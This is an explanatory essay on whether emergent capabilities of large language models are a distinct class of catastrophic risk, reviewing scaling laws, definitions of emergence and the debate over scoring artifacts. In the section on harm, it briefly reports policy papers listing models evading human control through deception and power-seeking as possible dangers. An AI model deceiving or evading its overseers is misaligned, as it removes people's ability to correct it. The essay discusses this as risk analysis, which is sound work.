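# Emergent AI capabilities as a separate category of catastrophic risk

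## What the question means

Emergent capabilities are abilities that a large AI model has, that smaller models of the same kind lack, and that nobody predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. AI researchers took the idea from physics, and since about 2022 it has also been part of debates about safety. Some researchers and policymakers believe that very large AI systems gain dangerous capabilities nobody anticipated, and that risk assessments should list this as a separate danger, alongside others such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others argue that researchers can usually predict such capabilities from smaller models and earlier trends. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because "emergent" has two technical meanings, and the one common in AI combines properties that can occur separately.

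### Training, compute and prediction error

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Inside the program is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training begins with these numbers set at random, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens. At each position an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly, so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. Training pushes down the average prediction error, or loss:

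L = −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the i-th of N tokens, k is the number of earlier tokens the model uses, and Θ is the model's parameters. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the error on that token is 0.69; at one in ten, it is 2.30. Developers don't program in how to add or what a sonnet is. The model learns such things because they help it predict tokens. Developers then adjust the model further in post-training, using worked examples and rewards for good answers.

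The usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), training compute has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, when the transformer, the network design behind today's models, appeared.

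As compute rises, the loss falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to such a curve. Its simplest form is L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which started most of the present debate, reports that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

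The score on a particular task can jump while the loss falls smoothly, for at least two reasons. The first is that the loss is a mean over a huge number of tokens, and very few of them depend on, say, knowing how to add three-digit numbers. A model could go from hopeless to competent at addition while the mean hardly changed. The second is the way tests are scored. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right, and treat the tokens as independent. A model that gets each token right half the time then gets about one answer in a thousand right. At 80% per token it gets about one in nine, and at 95% it gets 60% of them. Steady improvement on the tokens therefore shows up in the test scores as a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in their own data, where the prediction error on several tasks fell while the scores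 stayed near chance. How many of the reported jumps come from scoring alone is an empirical question, and people still dispute it.

Models with lower loss, meaning those that predict text better, tend to score better on most tasks, as an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out. But the loss alone does not show at what point a given skill becomes usable.

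Compute is also an imperfect measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger training runs. Two successive models can therefore be similar in size but differ considerably in capability, and a jump in capability between them need not result from scale.

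### Capabilities, frontier models and the use of a risk category

A capability is something a model can do when properly prompted and equipped, whether or not it does it unasked. The definition mentions prompting because researchers discovered that asking existing models to "think step by step" could make them much better at mathematics without changing the models. This was an improvement in elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do.

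Kearns borrows a term from psychology and treats a capability as a construct, a quantity that test scores can estimate but nobody can measure directly. A score may be high because the test questions leaked into the training text, or low because the prompt was poor. CSET also notes that tests can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. So when someone reports that a capability appeared in a certain model, only the test result may be new.

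A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, with capabilities at or near the highest level of its time. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 but is far behind it now. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the failure of vital systems, though legal definitions set their own thresholds.

Assessors group dangers that share a cause, a path from the cause to the harm, a way of measuring them or a remedy, because one test or safeguard can then serve for several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides its subject, more or less by cause, into malicious use (such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, loss of human control) and systemic risks (the effects of wide deployment on things like employment). It has no separate category for unpredicted capabilities,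 which it discusses among the technical difficulties of managing every other risk.

Someone could contest that choice. The case for a separate entry is much stronger if unforeseen capabilities call for a precaution that no other entry would prompt than if they merely make the other entries harder to fill in. In a building's safety plan, for example, "things that happen suddenly" looks like a bad category, since a burst pipe and a chimney fire call for different repairs. But suddenness may still justify a precaution of this kind, such as an emergency fund or a neighbour with a spare key.

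### Two senses of emergence

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti and colleagues, dates the word "emergent" to G. Lewes in 1877 and credits its wide use to the physicist Philip Anderson. In this older sense, an emergent property is a property of a whole that is not evident in its parts. In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear."

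Anderson's first example is a series of molecules. An ammonia molecule is shaped like a pyramid and turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never flips. The change along this series is gradual, but a chemist who knew only ammonia would wrongly expect the sugar to flip too. Other changes are abrupt. Anderson says that very large collections of atoms undergo sharp "phase transitions" into states with new properties.

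His examples also differ in how surprising they were. Scientists in the mid-nineteenth century could deduce the regularity of crystals without complicated reasoning. But after physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in certain cold materials, they took another 30 years to explain it. So emergence in the older sense can be gradual or abrupt, and expected or unexpected.

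Emergence in this sense is also widespread. Ant colonies and market prices show it, and so does every ability of a neural network, because programmers specify only the network's structure and training procedure. CSET therefore concludes that this kind of emergence is the rule in deep learning. Since harmless and dangerous abilities are all emergent in this sense, emergence cannot define a separate class of risk.

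The sense that matters for the safety debate is narrower and dates from 2022. In January of that year, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's idea to machine learning in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He used "emergence" for qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp ones. Wei and colleagues adapted his definition a few months later, calling an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. They also described a typical pattern, in which performance stays near random until scale reaches some threshold and then rises well above random. They called this pattern a phase transition, dropping Steinhardt's distinction between the two terms.

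The inference marked by "thus" is weak, because an ability that small models lack need not come as a surprise in large ones. Some related measurement may have been rising all along. As CSET observes, the formal definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although both are plainly part of the paper's intended meaning. Read literally, the definition would also cover a professional basketball player's skills, because the player lacked them at age five.

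*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) finds that AI researchers use "emergence" for sudden jumps in accuracy, surprising results, and anything a model can do without explicit training for it. It argues that in complexity science, emergence requires a new and shorter description of a system that still predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics is such a description because it predicts how water flows from bulk quantities like mass and pressure and ignores the individual molecules. Emergence in this sense does not require an abrupt change. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, is less strict and treats the comparison between language models and phase transitions as more than a metaphor.

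The outcome of this argument probably matters little for a risk assessment, because a model that can write working attack software is equally dangerous whether or not its network contains a compressed description of anything. It does matter that people use "emergent" in several senses. The most useful definition is that an emergent capability is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predicted by extrapolation from the smaller ones. Whether a capability counts as emergent therefore depends partly on the forecaster, and a capability could lose the label because someone found a better method of extrapolation, even if the models stayed the same.

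### Four properties under one word

A capability is *sudden* if scores on it rise from near zero to high over a small increase in scale, or between two successive models. A sudden change can still be predictable. For example, water stays liquid as it cools, then freezes at 0°C.

A capability is *untargeted* if the developer did not set out to train it. It can still develop gradually and predictably, just as a courier who delivers parcels for years learns the city's streets without being taught them.

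A capability or behaviour is *unforeseen in kind* if nobody had listed it as a danger before it appeared. For example, suppose a family spends several weeks teaching its dog to open doors for a grandmother in a wheelchair, and one evening the dog lets itself out onto the main road. The family taught the skill on purpose and watched it develop gradually, but nobody had listed it as a danger.

A danger is *unforeseen in timing* if forecasters expected it, but it came earlier or stronger than they predicted. Parents make this mistake if they plan to fit a stair gate by the time their baby is eleven months old, but find the baby halfway up the stairs at eight months.

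The same separations occur in machine learning. Steinhardt describes "grokking" in networks that researchers trained on small mathematical datasets. After 1,000 training steps, the networks' accuracy was perfect on examples they had seen and close to zero on new ones. Around step 100,000, accuracy on new examples suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. The improvement was abrupt even though the researchers were training for exactly this task, and it came with longer training of the same network rather than with a bigger one. Conversely, some of the studies that Krakauer and colleagues cite call analogical or legal reasoning emergent simply because nobody trained the models for it, which leaves open how gradually the ability arrived.

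Steinhardt ran a forecasting competition that illustrates errors about timing. According to CSET, researchers who made predictions in 2021 dramatically underestimated how language models would score on certain tests by 2022, though the forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate. The tests already existed, so the researchers knew what to look for and were wrong only about when it would happen. A capability that no one has thought to measure is a different problem, because no one has made a forecast about it.

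Several properties can occur together. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which was a surprise because nobody had explicitly trained it to do so. Performance also rose steeply with size. On one translation test, going from 100 million to 400 million parameters raised the score from 5 to 25 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Cases like this are probably why a single word seemed enough to cover all of these properties.

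A danger cannot be unforeseen in both senses under the same description, because a danger that is on no list has no expected date that it could arrive before. Whether it counts as unforeseen in kind depends on how broadly the list describes dangers. If the list has an entry as broad as "misuse of computers", hardly anything in that field can be unforeseen in kind, whereas almost anything new will qualify if the list names each technique separately. Anyone who claims that a danger was unforeseen therefore has to say which list and which forecast they mean.

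The properties also create different problems for an assessor. A capability that appears suddenly gives less warning. If the developer wasn't aiming for the capability, its training plans are a poor guide to where to look. When a danger is unforeseen in kind, no test for it will exist, but when only its timing is unforeseen, a test may well exist and the safeguard may not be ready. One remedy is unlikely to solve all of these problems, which bears directly on whether the properties make up one category.

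The question is whether capabilities that appear in frontier models unforeseen, in kind or in timing, form a separate class of catastrophic risk with its own cause, path to harm, measure or remedy, or are only one of the ways that dangers already on the list can surprise an assessor. To settle this, an assessor will want to start with the strongest case for a separate class, then check whether the reported jumps in capability remain when the scoring changes. The next steps are to try to forecast a capability from smaller models and to test the claim on a real case, the software exploits of 2026. The assessor can then use the results to decide where unforeseen capabilities belong in the assessment, set test dates and safety margins for what the forecasts miss, and start searching for dangers that are on no list.

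## Stating the case for a separate class of risk

The argument for treating unforeseen capabilities as a separate class of catastrophic risk has four premises:

1. Larger models gain capabilities that smaller models lack.
2. Nobody can reliably forecast these capabilities.
3. Some of them could cause catastrophic harm.
4. The existing categories of AI risk, such as misuse, accident and loss of control, do not cover the resulting danger.

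If all four hold, the argument goes, the danger needs a class of its own.

These premises come from different people, and most of those who argue that capabilities are unpredictable and potentially dangerous never claim that the existing categories fail to cover them. Premises 1 to 3 show only that a catastrophe could surprise an assessor, and a surprising catastrophe can still fit an existing category, just as an unexpected flood is still classed as a flood. Even with premise 4, the conclusion needs one more step, because dangers that fit no existing category might not share a cause or remedy that would justify grouping them.

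### Predictable averages, unpredictable abilities

Premises 1 and 2 draw mostly on work by a group at the AI company Anthropic. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that large models are predictable on average but not on specific tasks. A model's loss is easier to predict than its score on a single task, they wrote, much as a season's weather is easier to predict than a given day's. Steinhardt (2021) had already warned, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, that emergence can quickly make machine-learning systems look different from before.

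A scaling law lets developers work out beforehand what a bigger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be overall, which makes the investment look safe. The bigger model also comes with abilities that nobody predicted.

Three-digit addition is the best known of the group's examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion version scored 60%. In a family of Google models, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

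These figures support premise 1 well and premise 2 less well. The step from 13 to 175 billion parameters is a thirteenfold increase, so the addition scores leave open how abrupt the change was. Ganguli and colleagues also don't compare any of the three results with a forecast that somebody had made beforehand. A curve that stays flat and then climbs looks unpredictable, but all it proves is that a person who extended the flat part with a ruler would have been wrong. (Whether the scoring itself produces such climbs is a separate dispute.)

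Premise 1 would fail for a particular capability if better elicitation brought it out in the smaller models too, because the larger model would then only have made the capability easier to find. Testing premise 2 requires a track record of forecasts that people made from smaller models before training the larger one, with a stated margin of error. Frequent misses would support the premise, and a long run of accurate forecasts across different capabilities would count heavily against it.

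Even an excellent forecasting record would not refute the whole premise, because nobody can forecast a score on a test that doesn't exist yet. Steinhardt offers a partial answer in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. He suggests that a capability is a good candidate to appear next if existing models lack it and it would help them reach a lower loss. He finds that this rule fits many past cases, though predicting new ones is harder.

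### Capabilities that nobody looked for

Ganguli and colleagues also tested an ability that nobody had set out to create. They used data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked language models to predict from a short description whether each defendant would offend again. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm that produces risk scores for defendants.

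The model was also biased. When the description included race, it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Without race, the model's ratio was 1.5. The researchers chose this task because they think nobody should use language models for it, and they wanted to show that a model can acquire an objectionable skill without anyone noticing.

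The example is a good one, but the skill improved gradually, whereas the addition scores jumped. Accuracy rose with the size of the model, and above about 12 billion parameters the bias rose smoothly too. Nobody had aimed for the skill, or knew about it until someone asked the model for it. An assessor who watched only for jumps would have missed it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI developers, includes this kind of ignorance in what it calls the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". According to the paper, dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release. A developer can fail to predict a capability before training the model, or fail to detect it when testing the finished model.

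Detection fails partly because a general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could test, and partly because people keep finding new ways to use a model after its release. They train it further on specialised data, connect it to a search engine or a calculator, or have another model search for better prompts. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools available. People discover some behaviours only years after release, as when a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the same string, it replied with a definition of the word "distribute". This was harmless, but no developer had known about it.

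Few of these later discoveries have much to do with model size. A model that gains an ability because someone gave it a search engine has the same parameters as before, and a smaller model might have gained the ability too. Many of these cases therefore don't meet the definition of an emergent capability. A defender of the argument could reasonably rewrite premise 1 to say that new models, and new ways of using old ones, keep producing capabilities that assessors haven't seen. That version is harder to attack, since it would hold even if every reported jump turned out to be an effect of scoring, but it gives up the link between danger and scale that made the original claim distinctive.

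### Harm from dangers that already have names

For premise 3, Anderljung and colleagues give four examples of capabilities that could be dangerous enough to matter. A model might let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, or produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader. It might also carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, or evade human control through deception. They wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not appear to have these capabilities, but argued that regulators should assume the next generation could have them.

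Finding out whether a capability adds to the danger requires experiments, which are slow. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which groups with and without access to a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. The model did not seem to help. Researchers needed almost a year after the release of GPT-4 to develop and run trials of this kind. Such trials can support premise 3 by showing that people with a model do measurably better at something dangerous than people without one. Repeated null results would weaken the premise for the models and tasks tested, but the trials provide little evidence about later models.

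It is hard to find examples that support both this premise and premise 4. To make catastrophic harm credible, an author has to name a capability that could cause it, which puts that capability on a list of known dangers. All four examples above are already listed. They might arrive earlier than expected, but they are not unforeseen kinds of danger. The examples that best support premise 3 therefore don't show that existing categories leave something out. Someone arguing for a separate class cannot give a current example of a danger that nobody has thought of, so they have to rely on past cases in which a list turned out to be incomplete.

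### A strong and a weak version

The claim about unforeseen capabilities comes in two strengths.

The strong version of the case is that emergent capabilities are a class of catastrophic risk on a level with misuse, accident and loss of control. An assessor who dealt perfectly with every other class would still leave out part of the danger. The weak version is that unforeseen capabilities make every existing class harder to assess. In that case, any harm will come through misuse, accident or loss of control, and the assessor will have underestimated that class.

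A little notation makes the difference clearer. Let C be a catastrophe that a given model causes, and let L mean that it comes from a danger on the assessor's list. Then

P(C) = P(C and L) + P(C and not L).

Testing for listed dangers and guarding against them lowers the first term. In the strong version of the case, the second term is large enough to matter, and work aimed at the first doesn't reliably reduce it. In the weak version, a sensibly written list leaves the second term small, and surprises mainly mean that the first term was misestimated. A danger whose timing is the only surprise still falls under L, so it can't support the strong version.

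Most writers on the problem hold the weak version. Anderljung and colleagues describe harm that comes "via misuse or accident" and list three regulatory challenges: unexpected capabilities, the difficulty of controlling released models, and the speed with which models spread. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett repeats those three and adds the difficulty of assessing risk at all and poor risk management by developers. He notes in passing that some researchers doubt whether emergent capabilities are a basic feature of scaling. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models in the way aircraft are licensed, says emergent capabilities pose "a significant risk for model safety" but treats them as only one of many technical safety issues.

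*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, makes the weak version of the case, although a reader who saw only its table of issues might take it for the strong one. The table lists "emergent capabilities" separately from dangerous and latent capabilities, but the issues in it are things that shape catastrophic risks. The catastrophes Drexel and Withers name are nuclear escalation, biological attacks and financial meltdowns, and they observe that many are variants of problems the US government already treats as national security priorities. They also expect catastrophes to come mostly from several issues in combination.

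*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, comes closest to the strong version. They list "emergent functionality" as a separate speculative hazard, on the same level as weaponization, deception and power-seeking behaviour. To address it, they propose anomaly detection, which would flag novel changes in a model, and transparency tools for identifying new functions. But they also recommend anomaly detection against weaponization and deception, so that remedy does not distinguish emergent functionality from those hazards.

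### The best reason for a separate class

An obvious objection to the strong version is that misuse and accident together cover nearly all harms, since either somebody meant the harm or nobody did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already covers both, under malicious use and malfunctions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also defines loss of control broadly, as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, whatever capability led to this. Premise 4 is therefore close to false if read literally.

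The best reply is that testers work from a list of specific capabilities rather than a broad category such as misuse, and that list can have gaps even when the broader categories have none. A survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), already has a category for AI systems that develop capabilities for mass harm, but it also lists the specific capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation. If a danger is missing from the detailed list, no one writes a test for it. A broad category lets an assessor classify the harm after it occurs but is little use before then.

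Missing a dangerous capability can have serious consequences because developers act on test results. Suppose a company tests a new model for every capability on its list, finds nothing alarming, and publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. A user later discovers that the model is good at something dangerous that wasn't on the list. The company cannot recall the copies. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Keeping a model private doesn't remove the problem, because a company that doesn't know its model is dangerous has less reason to protect it from thieves. Anderljung and colleagues note that people may not learn how important it was to keep a model from spreading until after it has spread.

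CFG compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. It concludes that governments should supplement testing with measures such as liability rules, hardware controls and secure research facilities.

This reasoning is sound, but it supports taking precautions more directly than it supports a separate class of risk. Anderljung and colleagues propose several precautions that don't depend on naming a danger. Developers would avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, and repeat a light version of the risk assessment on released models about every three months. Where tests find no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty, developers would restrict who can obtain the parameters and monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months. Each of these precautions would also help against listed dangers, since a quarterly check could catch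 an early cyber capability as easily as an unheard-of one. A defender of the strong version needs at least one precaution that is justified only by dangers nobody has listed.

Other ways of sorting risks suggest further tests of premise 4. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups risks by the mitigation they need, and for that reason has no separate category even for loss of control. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), each category of catastrophe implies a distinct causal pathway and possibly its own distribution of losses, which would be hard to specify for dangers nobody has identified. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists unpredictability, along with race dynamics and indifference, as a factor that makes other risks worse.

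Assessors can also test the premise against past cases, provided they decide in advance how detailed a list must be. A fair standard is to count a danger as listed if a tester could have worked out from the entry what to test. Serious dangers from capabilities that no list described in that much detail would support the strong version. The weak version is enough if the serious surprises have consistently been listed dangers that arrived early.

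## Checking whether a sudden jump comes from the scoring

The claim that nobody can forecast dangerous capabilities relies heavily on graphs of test scores that stay flat as models grow and then climb steeply. An assessor who sees such a graph should find out whether the models changed abruptly or improved steadily in a way the scoring hid. Researchers have argued about this since 2023, and their experiments suggest some checks that take fairly little effort.

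### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues took many of their examples from published results on five families of language models: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Each family came in several sizes, so the researchers could plot scores against training compute. The tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and the MMLU exam. Several came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests.

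On BIG-Bench's arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. LaMDA models needed about 10²³, five times as much. Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, required the largest increase in compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations without the redesign they had suggested.

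These thresholds depend on the model as well as the task. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, with more than twice as many parameters, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design differences may explain this. They also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand to see which kinds tended to show sudden jumps in performance, and found no clear pattern. Arithmetic is the best-known example, but a relatively low share of arithmetic tasks showed jumps.

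### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. Their derivation starts with an ordinary scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c > 0 and α < 0.

Since the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the right token's probability, that probability is

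p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer has m tokens and counts only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

accuracy ≈ p(N)^m = exp(−m(N/c)^α).

A tester could instead count the wrong tokens. The expected number is about m(1 − p(N)), which falls linearly as p(N) rises. Schaeffer and colleagues used a version of this count called token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer.

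For an answer of ten tokens, the two methods give very different pictures of the same improvement:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first and second rows, errors fall by three per answer, but the exact-match score rises by only 11 percentage points. Between the third and fourth rows, errors fall by less than one per answer, and the score rises by 55 points.

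The independence assumption is false. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the assumption because the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

Multiple-choice tests can distort scores in a different way. A model usually scores 1 on a question if it gives the right option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that as models get larger, the probability of the right option rises from 20% to 30% to 40%, while one wrong option stays at 35%. The score goes from 0 to 0 to 1. This explains a jump on a single question better than a jump on a whole exam, because the exam's average will still rise gradually if different questions change from 0 to 1 at different model sizes.

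### Scoring the same answers twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they required the whole answer to be right, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly, so the difference must have come from the scoring.

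Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the flat part of the curve. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest models performed above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

The experiment used only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a sharp change between those two sizes would have been hard to see. Token edit distance is also a crude measure of arithmetic. The sum of 2,341 and 4,527 is 6,868, and the answers 6,869 and 1,868 each have one wrong digit, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. A falling edit distance shows that the model is getting more digits right, but not whether it is learning to add.

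### Looking for jumps across many scores

If an ability appears abruptly, the jump should appear under any reasonable scoring method. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared the 39 preferred scoring methods in BIG-Bench. To detect possible jumps, they divided the total change in a model family's score by the typical step from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared step). Five models that score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 get a value of 4 on this measure, while five that score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 get 40.

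At most five of the 39 scoring methods produced possible jumps. In a separate set of jumps that Jason Wei had identified by hand, more than 92% occurred under two methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and Schaeffer and colleagues take the lack of jumps under the other methods as support for their explanation. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if most tasks used only those two methods.

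"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Some other jumps may be due to chance. About 220 tasks, 40 scores and ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations, and a few would probably look abrupt by luck.

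"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes experiments that created jumps on purpose. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff they chose, and the networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly. Requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row had a similar effect. These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but they don't show that it created any particular jump in a language model.

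Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis. They say explicitly that they aren't claiming language models cannot have such abilities. Some readers thought the paper proved more than this. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the paper had "debunked" the 2022 findings.

### Jumps that remain under other scores

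Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, warning that exact-match scoring can make a series of small improvements look like a jump. They tried scores that give partial credit for overlap with the right answer, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and still saw jumps on three tasks. But simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that these scores also change abruptly. One version of ROUGE fell steeply when they raised the chance of an error on each token from 5% to 10%. Partial credit is therefore useful for this check only if it increases roughly in proportion to the underlying skill.

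Du, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 tests, regardless of their size or how much text they had seen.

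On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. Du and colleagues think the difference arises because these four tests are harder, requiring broader knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

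They then rescored the two exams with continuous measures, and the threshold remained. The probability that models gave to the right option stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each option 25% gets a Brier score of

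(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that puts all its probability on a wrong answer gets a Brier score of 2, and lower scores are better. It can therefore improve from 2 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability more evenly across the answers. In these experiments, the score stayed at 0.75 or higher until the loss crossed the threshold.

Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options rose together as models grew, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two separated only at a certain size, and accuracy then increased substantially. A similar effect might at least partly explain LaMDA's smooth Brier scores. Smooth results on a continuous score therefore don't rule out a real change, even though all-or-nothing scores can create an apparent one.

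Du and colleagues' result gives only limited support to the idea of sudden emergence. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends but has no vertical jump. The team used continuous scores on only two exams. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how the developers divide it into tokens, so nobody can apply it directly to another company's model. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

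### Differences between training runs

Studies of single training runs provide better evidence of abrupt change. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a set of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size. Each run had a different seed, the number that sets a network's random starting point.

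One of their tasks was to continue a repeated string. Depending on the seed, some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Runs of the same size also learned it at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The researchers found the same broad pattern on three other tasks. One was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the model has to work out who receives the drink.

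Neither long answers nor all-or-nothing scoring can explain these jumps. Each task required only one token, and the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring saved copies of the model. Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens it uses at each position. In the string task, some heads learned to attend to the previous token and others to find the token to copy. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy just after a jump into the copy just before it, they recovered most of the improvement.

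These models are tiny and the skills are very simple. The main measurements use a single example of each task, although the researchers report that the findings also hold with several examples. The jumps show that a language model can learn abruptly even when the scoring doesn't contribute to the jump. They occurred over the course of training, so they don't show that a frontier model will gain a complicated ability in one step.

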